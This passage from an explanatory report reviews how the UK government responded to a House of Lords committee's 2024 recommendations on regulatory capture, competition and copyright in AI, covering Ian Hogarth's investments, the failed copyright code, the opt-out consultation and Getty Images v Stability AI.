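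The committee concentrated on rules that keep small firms out, but large companies can also benefit when the government writes no rules for them. Delay has been the more relevant danger in Britain, where no costly licensing system for AI models has appeared, though this does not prove that large companies caused the delay.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

The committee's main case study was Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies before the government asked him to lead its work on AI safety. He told members that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, had gone through all his investments and agreed what to do about each. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to take an unpaid job.

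Stowell thanked Hogarth and suggested that publishing the details would protect him. He agreed, but thought it should wait until the sales were complete. Stowell wrote to Munby ten days later. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and should stay private. She offered to meet Stowell instead.

After that private meeting, the committee said it was reassured by how seriously the government took the matter. It found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But it criticised the lack of transparency, because the public did not know what kinds of measures DSIT had agreed or when they would be complete. For senior AI roles, the committee wanted a public statement within six months of appointment confirming that the agreed measures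 were complete.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he started. Four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT considered out of scope.

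According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the sale prices were those of June 2023, so Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. He stayed out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but took no part in its decisions about companies directly within the Institute's scope.

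These were strong safeguards. It is also hard to infer a simple motive from the holdings, because Anthropic sells closed models and Stability AI releases open ones. But DSIT could have published most of this information much earlier without revealing any share prices, and its secrecy exposed Hogarth to suspicion that the facts did not support.

Stowell sent the inquiry's last letter, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2024), on 29 October, eleven days after the register appeared. In the Lords debate three weeks later, she welcomed DSIT's publication of senior figures' interests and said it set "a really good example to everyone else".

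### Declaring interests was not enough

Disclosure deals with an individual's finances. It does nothing about a team of honest officials who all learned about AI in the same few companies, so the committee also proposed changes to how government makes policy:

- make market competition an explicit objective of AI policy, and work with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to keep the market under close review;
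- assess how each new policy or standard would affect competition;
- use "red teaming", in which people try to find the flaws in a policy before ministers adopt it, along with outside criticism;
- train officials in the technology;
- publish proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

The government's April 2024 response addressed some of these concerns. Donelan agreed that open-source AI would help competition and said the government would try to spare valuable open-source work in any rules for highly capable models. Her answer on competition cited the CMA and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which was then before Parliament. Her only answer on regulatory capture was that people joining the Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which DSIT would then manage.

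Stowell was "disappointed", and wrote on 2 May that safeguards needed "to go beyond declaring interests". She said that even an unfounded perception of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She asked again for an explicit competition objective, and for the government to build it into the design and review of new policies.

Donelan replied on 16 May that promoting competition was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. She also argued that DSIT had brought technical expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality", and that the Institute was not a regulator and would "not determine government regulation".

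In-house experts help prevent the first step towards capture. They guard less well against the third, because the Institute's team had, in Donelan's words, "experience from leading AI companies", and she expected it to provide "foundational insights" for regulation. She did not take up red teaming, competition assessments or the publication of draft standards, though all three would have been cheap.

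### Competition policy after the report

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act became law on 24 May 2024. The committee had "regularly called for such a Bill", as Stowell (2023) reminded the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch. Under the Act, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched power in a digital market, and can then impose rules on its conduct. This works better for search engines than for LLMs, because in a young market the CMA may have to wait until a company has the entrenched power that the committee wanted to prevent.

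In April 2024 the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six large technology firms. It then examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but by March 2025 it had concluded that none qualified for investigation under merger law.

In January 2025 ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for growth, replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink. The interim chair was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. His appointment was awkward for anyone worried about regulatory capture, but the CMA continued to act against large companies. That October it gave Google strategic market status in search, which covered its AI-generated summaries but not the Gemini assistant.

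Ministers also formed closer ties with the developers. Stowell had complained in the 2024 debate that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted to treat technology companies like nation states. The government signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, both partly about using AI in public services. These companies now advise the government and hope to sell to it, and any law on frontier models would apply to them.

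Competition from open models has remained stronger than the committee feared. The committee predicted that open models were unlikely to outclass the best closed ones within three years, and so far this is correct. But the best open models are now only months behind. British firms therefore have good alternatives to the closed developers, as long as companies in China and the US keep publishing their models.

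People have continued to move between government and AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who set up the Institute as Prime Minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The official advice on the appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, records one meeting with the company, at a roundtable, and "no suggestion" that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job.

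Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, joined Anthropic in 2026 and at first planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on high-risk science. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". A government department had reviewed and cleared the arrangement, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Clifford resigned as the agency's chair five days after joining Anthropic.

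## What did the committee conclude about copyright, and what has happened since?

The committee had "even deeper concerns" about copyright than about regulatory capture. It thought technology companies were profiting from other people's work without asking or paying, and that ministers were avoiding the question of whether this was legal.

Text and data mining means using computers to find patterns in large collections of works, including to train AI. It usually involves copying the works, and under UK law copying a protected work requires a licence or an exception. Parliament has made an exception for non-commercial research but not for commercial mining.

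In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body for patents and copyright, proposed to allow commercial data mining too. The committee attacked the plan in an earlier report on the creative industries, and ministers dropped it in 2023. According to Lewis Silkin's *Connected tech* (2024), they promised a code of practice instead. DLA Piper's *AI and copyright* says the code was meant to make commercial licences for data mining easier to obtain while protecting copyright holders. The IPO set up a working group to write it by summer 2023.

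### One news article, from website to model

Suppose a newspaper publishes a 600-word article online and an AI company uses it to train an LLM.

The company's web crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, downloads the article and stores it in a dataset. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that developers infringed copyright "on an absolutely massive scale" when they collected, stored and handled text. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property lawyer at Brunel University London, pointed out that the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". Microsoft argued that mining publicly available, legally accessed works should not require a licence.

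Software then splits the article into roughly 800 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number. A person could not read the numbers, but software can turn them back into the article, so they may still count as a copy. A developer might argue that any copy at this stage is temporary and falls under the 1988 Act's exception for transient or incidental copies. Bosher and Conway thought the exception was too narrow to cover LLMs.

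During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the predictions more accurate. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, whose work the committee cited, argued that the finished model contains only statistical representations of its training data. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said nobody could trace a given sentence back to even a handful of sources. On this view, the model is not a copy of the works it was trained on, even if the company copied them while building it.

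If a model answers a question about the news by reproducing an article, AI developers and rightsholders largely agree that this is a problem. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind said rightsholders' concerns would then be "very valid" and that the company tries to prevent it. If the model reports the same facts in new words, the newspaper may still lose a reader, but it has a much weaker claim because copyright protects expression, not facts. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, feared that such tools could make independent, commercially funded journalism impossible.

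### Reading, copying and paying

Microsoft compared training a model to reading. It argued that copyright does not extend to ideas and that everyone should have the right to learn from published works, using technology as a tool. Bosher thought the comparison misleading because developers are building commercial products. She told the committee that a developer's purpose mattered, not its technical method.

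Bosher's argument works better as a principle for policy than as a test of infringement. Under UK law, a commercial purpose rules out the research exception, but a court must still find that someone copied a protected work. Microsoft's argument is weaker because a training system, unlike a person reading an article, generally has to make a copy. The IPO would also have had little reason to propose an exception for commercial mining in 2022 if the law had already clearly allowed it.

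OpenAI said that "copyright law does not forbid training" and that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Meta, Stability AI and Microsoft warned that restricting data would make models less capable or more biased. The Society of Authors agreed that AI systems "would simply collapse" without creators' work, but concluded that companies should therefore pay for it. The Financial Times said developers could have used legal routes to its content but chose not to. OpenAI's deal with the Associated Press suggests that at least some payment was practical.

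Stability AI also relied on "fair use", a flexible American defence that UK law does not have. US courts have applied it inconsistently. In 2025 federal judges in California accepted it in cases against Anthropic and Meta over training LLMs on books. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected it in a case Thomson Reuters brought over copying to build training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). That case was about a legal search tool, so it does not settle whether fair use covers training LLMs.

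### Who should have to ask?

An opt-in system requires developers to get permission before using a work, while an opt-out system lets them use it unless the owner has objected. Stability AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha preferred opt-outs. Stability AI said that compulsory licences would "stifle AI development" and push it towards more permissive countries. Richard Mollet of RELX, an information business that both owns content and builds AI tools, said the EU's mixed system worked "tolerably well".

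Getty Images called opt-outs a way to "ask for forgiveness later", when copyright law requires permission first. Publishers' Licensing Services said that a model cannot easily unlearn an article, so an objection may come too late. DMG Media said that publishers could not always tell whether a crawler was collecting pages for a search engine or for AI training, so if they blocked it, they might lose search traffic that helps pay for their journalism.

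The sides also disagreed about whether licensing could supply enough data. A trillion words would fill about 1.7 billion articles of 600 words, too many for any company to negotiate for one at a time. The IP Federation, which represents businesses on intellectual property, said a licensing framework was "not feasible for large scale AI". The Copyright Licensing Agency said collective licences, which cover many owners' works in one agreement, already offered a practical route. The committee noted that some aggregators reportedly sold access to trillions of words. That makes the scale look like less of an obstacle, but leaves open what the licences would cost and whether the money would reach individual writers.

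### Unfair, but was it illegal?

The committee did not think it fair for technology firms to use rightsholders' data commercially "without permission or compensation" and make vast sums from it. It said that copyright exists to reward creators, prevent unauthorised use and encourage innovation, and that the legal framework was failing to achieve this.

The committee did not decide whether training infringes UK copyright. It called the application of the law "complex", but clearly sympathised with creators, writing that the value of LLMs did not justify "the violation of copyright law". The omission mattered because the remedy depends on the answer. If training already infringes, creators mainly need evidence and affordable ways to enforce their rights, but if it does not, Parliament would have to change the law to protect them.

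Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, would not give the government's legal view and said it was waiting for the courts. The committee thought this impractical. Rob Sherman of Meta expected the courts to take "a decade or more", and judges might decide cases on narrow grounds or the parties might settle. Meanwhile, the disputed practices would become normal. The committee asked the government to:

- publish its view on whether the law protects rightsholders sufficiently, with options for new legislation if there was major uncertainty;
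- set out options and prepare to resolve the dispute, by legislation if necessary, if the voluntary process had not succeeded by spring 2024;
- make sure the code gave rightsholders a way to check training data, and real control whether by opt-in or opt-out;
- get developers to declare whether their crawlers were collecting data for AI training;
- help create large licensed datasets, and use public procurement to encourage good practice.

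Google DeepMind said that letting people check training data would be technically "challenging". PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, answered that developers had designed the product and should have built in record-keeping from the start. That argument is persuasive for new models, but less so for models whose developers never kept good records.

### The code fails

The voluntary process collapsed in February 2024, just after the committee reported, when the government announced that the working group could not agree on a code. Donelan confirmed this in her April reply. She accepted that developers should be more open about training data, said officials were discussing the purposes of crawlers with interested parties, and pointed to private licensing deals. She would not comment on matters before the courts, and her section on copyright did not mention procurement. The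 Publishers Association complained that she had made no "tangible commitments", according to The Bookseller's *PA boss slams government response to Lords AI report*.

Stowell called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" in her letter of 2 May. She contrasted about £400 million for the AI Safety Institute with a "failed series of roundtables" on copyright. She argued that announcing an intention to clarify the law would not prejudice any court case, and that ministers' reluctance to act was "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". She also feared that a few large publishers would get licensing deals and smaller ones would not.

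Stowell was right about the court cases, because ministers can propose to change a law while judges are interpreting it. "Endorsement" was a little strong, because the government had also refused to create the exception that would have helped developers most. But delay favoured the companies already training on the disputed material.

Donelan replied on 16 May that the problem "may require legal clarification of the copyright framework", along with new technical tools. She had also agreed with her US counterpart to make transparency a focus of their talks. She gave no date for legislation, and the general election followed in July.

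### Labour tries an opt-out

On 17 December 2024 the Labour government opened a consultation with four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules. It preferred the last option, under which developers could have trained on anything they had lawful access to unless the owner had expressly reserved their rights. A newspaper, for example, would have had to object in a form that crawlers could read.

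The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and only 3 per cent of respondents backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). This figure does not measure public opinion, because most responses reflected the views of rightsholders and creative industries, and many followed template letters. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that some AI developers and researchers also criticised the plan, because they thought it was more restrictive than other countries' rules and so would not help attract AI development.

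The argument spread to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then going through Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed amendments to reinforce the application of copyright law to AI and make developers disclose the works they had used. More than 400 people from the creative industries supported the amendments in a letter to the Prime Minister. In a rival letter, AI founders, investors and academics called the amendments "a serious threat" to Britain's potential in AI.

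The two Houses sent the bill back and forth until they reached a compromise. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) describes the terms, which required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. Kidron had wanted a duty on developers, but the Act put only a reporting duty on ministers.

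### Getty Images v Stability AI

Meanwhile, one of the committee's witnesses, Getty, was suing another, Stability AI, in the High Court. Getty accused Stability AI of using Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped its primary claim, which included the copying of photographs during training, because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Montagnon notes in *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* that the judge, Joanna Smith, had wording added to the court's order to make clear that she had not ruled on that claim.

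That left a claim of secondary infringement. Getty argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported or distributed in the UK (Popple and Acton, 2026). Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025 because the model did not store or reproduce the photographs. Fairhurst (2026) reports in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* that Getty did win a limited trade mark claim over old versions of the model that reproduced its watermarks.

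A Munich court took a different view in a 2026 case about a music generator, between the German collecting society GEMA and the American company Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found that the model contained copies of songs because users could get the originals back out. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some information but still contains a recording. By this reasoning, the parameters would contain a copy of the news article if the model had memorised the text, but this would not make every model a copy of everything in its training data.

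Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported. The appeal is important because Britain cannot control training in other countries. If the High Court's reasoning stands, a developer can train a model abroad under looser rules and offer it in Britain without a licence, provided the model does not contain copies. Strict rules on training would then protect British creators less than they hope. Whichever side wins, the appeal will not decide whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright. The case was decided on narrow grounds, as the committee had warned might happen.

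### Two reports in twelve days

By 2026 the committee, now chaired by Baroness Keeley, had taken a firmer position. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), published on 6 March, said ministers should rule out a copyright exception for commercial text and data mining with an opt-out for rights holders. It also called for a legal duty to disclose training data, a licensing market that works for small creators, and protection against AI imitations of a person's voice, face or style.

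In 2024 the committee was open to either an opt-in or an opt-out system, and said the legal framework was failing. Stowell went further and wrote that copyright law "needs updating". The 2026 committee said the framework was not outdated and blamed unlicensed use and developers' secrecy. The consultation probably explains much of the change, because "updating" the law had come to mean weakening it.

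The committee called it "a poor bet" to sacrifice creative industries worth £124 billion a year for speculative gains in AI, a sector worth £11.8 billion. The sectors' relative size matters less than how much each would gain or lose from a change in the law, and the evidence on that was thin. The UK government acknowledged this on 18 March, saying it had "limited and uncertain evidence" about how copyright affects AI development.

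For that reason, ministers said they no longer preferred the opt-out and would not reform the law until they were confident of the effects. They said they would develop best practice on transparency, without ruling out later legislation, and would not intervene in the licensing market for now.

The government's reply to the committee, on 15 May, added little. Ministers had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. They did say the law already required developers to get licences, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). That is a clearer answer than Camrose gave in 2023, but only the courts can decide whether an exception covers a particular use. Keeley welcomed the retreat from the opt-out but wanted ministers also to reject a possible exception for commercial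 research and make transparency compulsory for large developers, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*.

### How many of the 2024 recommendations have ministers met?

Ministers have met none of the main recommendations in full, though they have made some progress on three.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a view on whether the law is sufficient | Partly met: ministers say the law already requires licences, but have not decided whether it needs to change |
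| Set out options and resolve the dispute if talks failed by spring 2024 | Partly met: four options appeared in December 2024, but no decision has followed |
| Let rightsholders check training data | Not met: ministers are reviewing voluntary best practice |
| Make developers declare what their crawlers are for | Not met: ministers favour industry standards and have imposed no general duty |
| Create large licensed datasets | Partly met: the government is developing a pilot marketplace, the Creative Content Exchange |

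The ability to check training data is probably the most important unmet recommendation, because without it the newspaper in the example may never learn that a developer used its article. Edward Phelan's petition for a legal duty of disclosure, *Protect creators' rights*, had more than 10,000 signatures when the government replied on 27 August 2026, again offering a review of best practice.

Burnham's reorganisation of government has also made it harder to tell who is in charge of copyright and AI. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which minister was now responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the review of creators' control over their work would appear, and when the government would begin the consultation on digital replicas it had planned for the summer.
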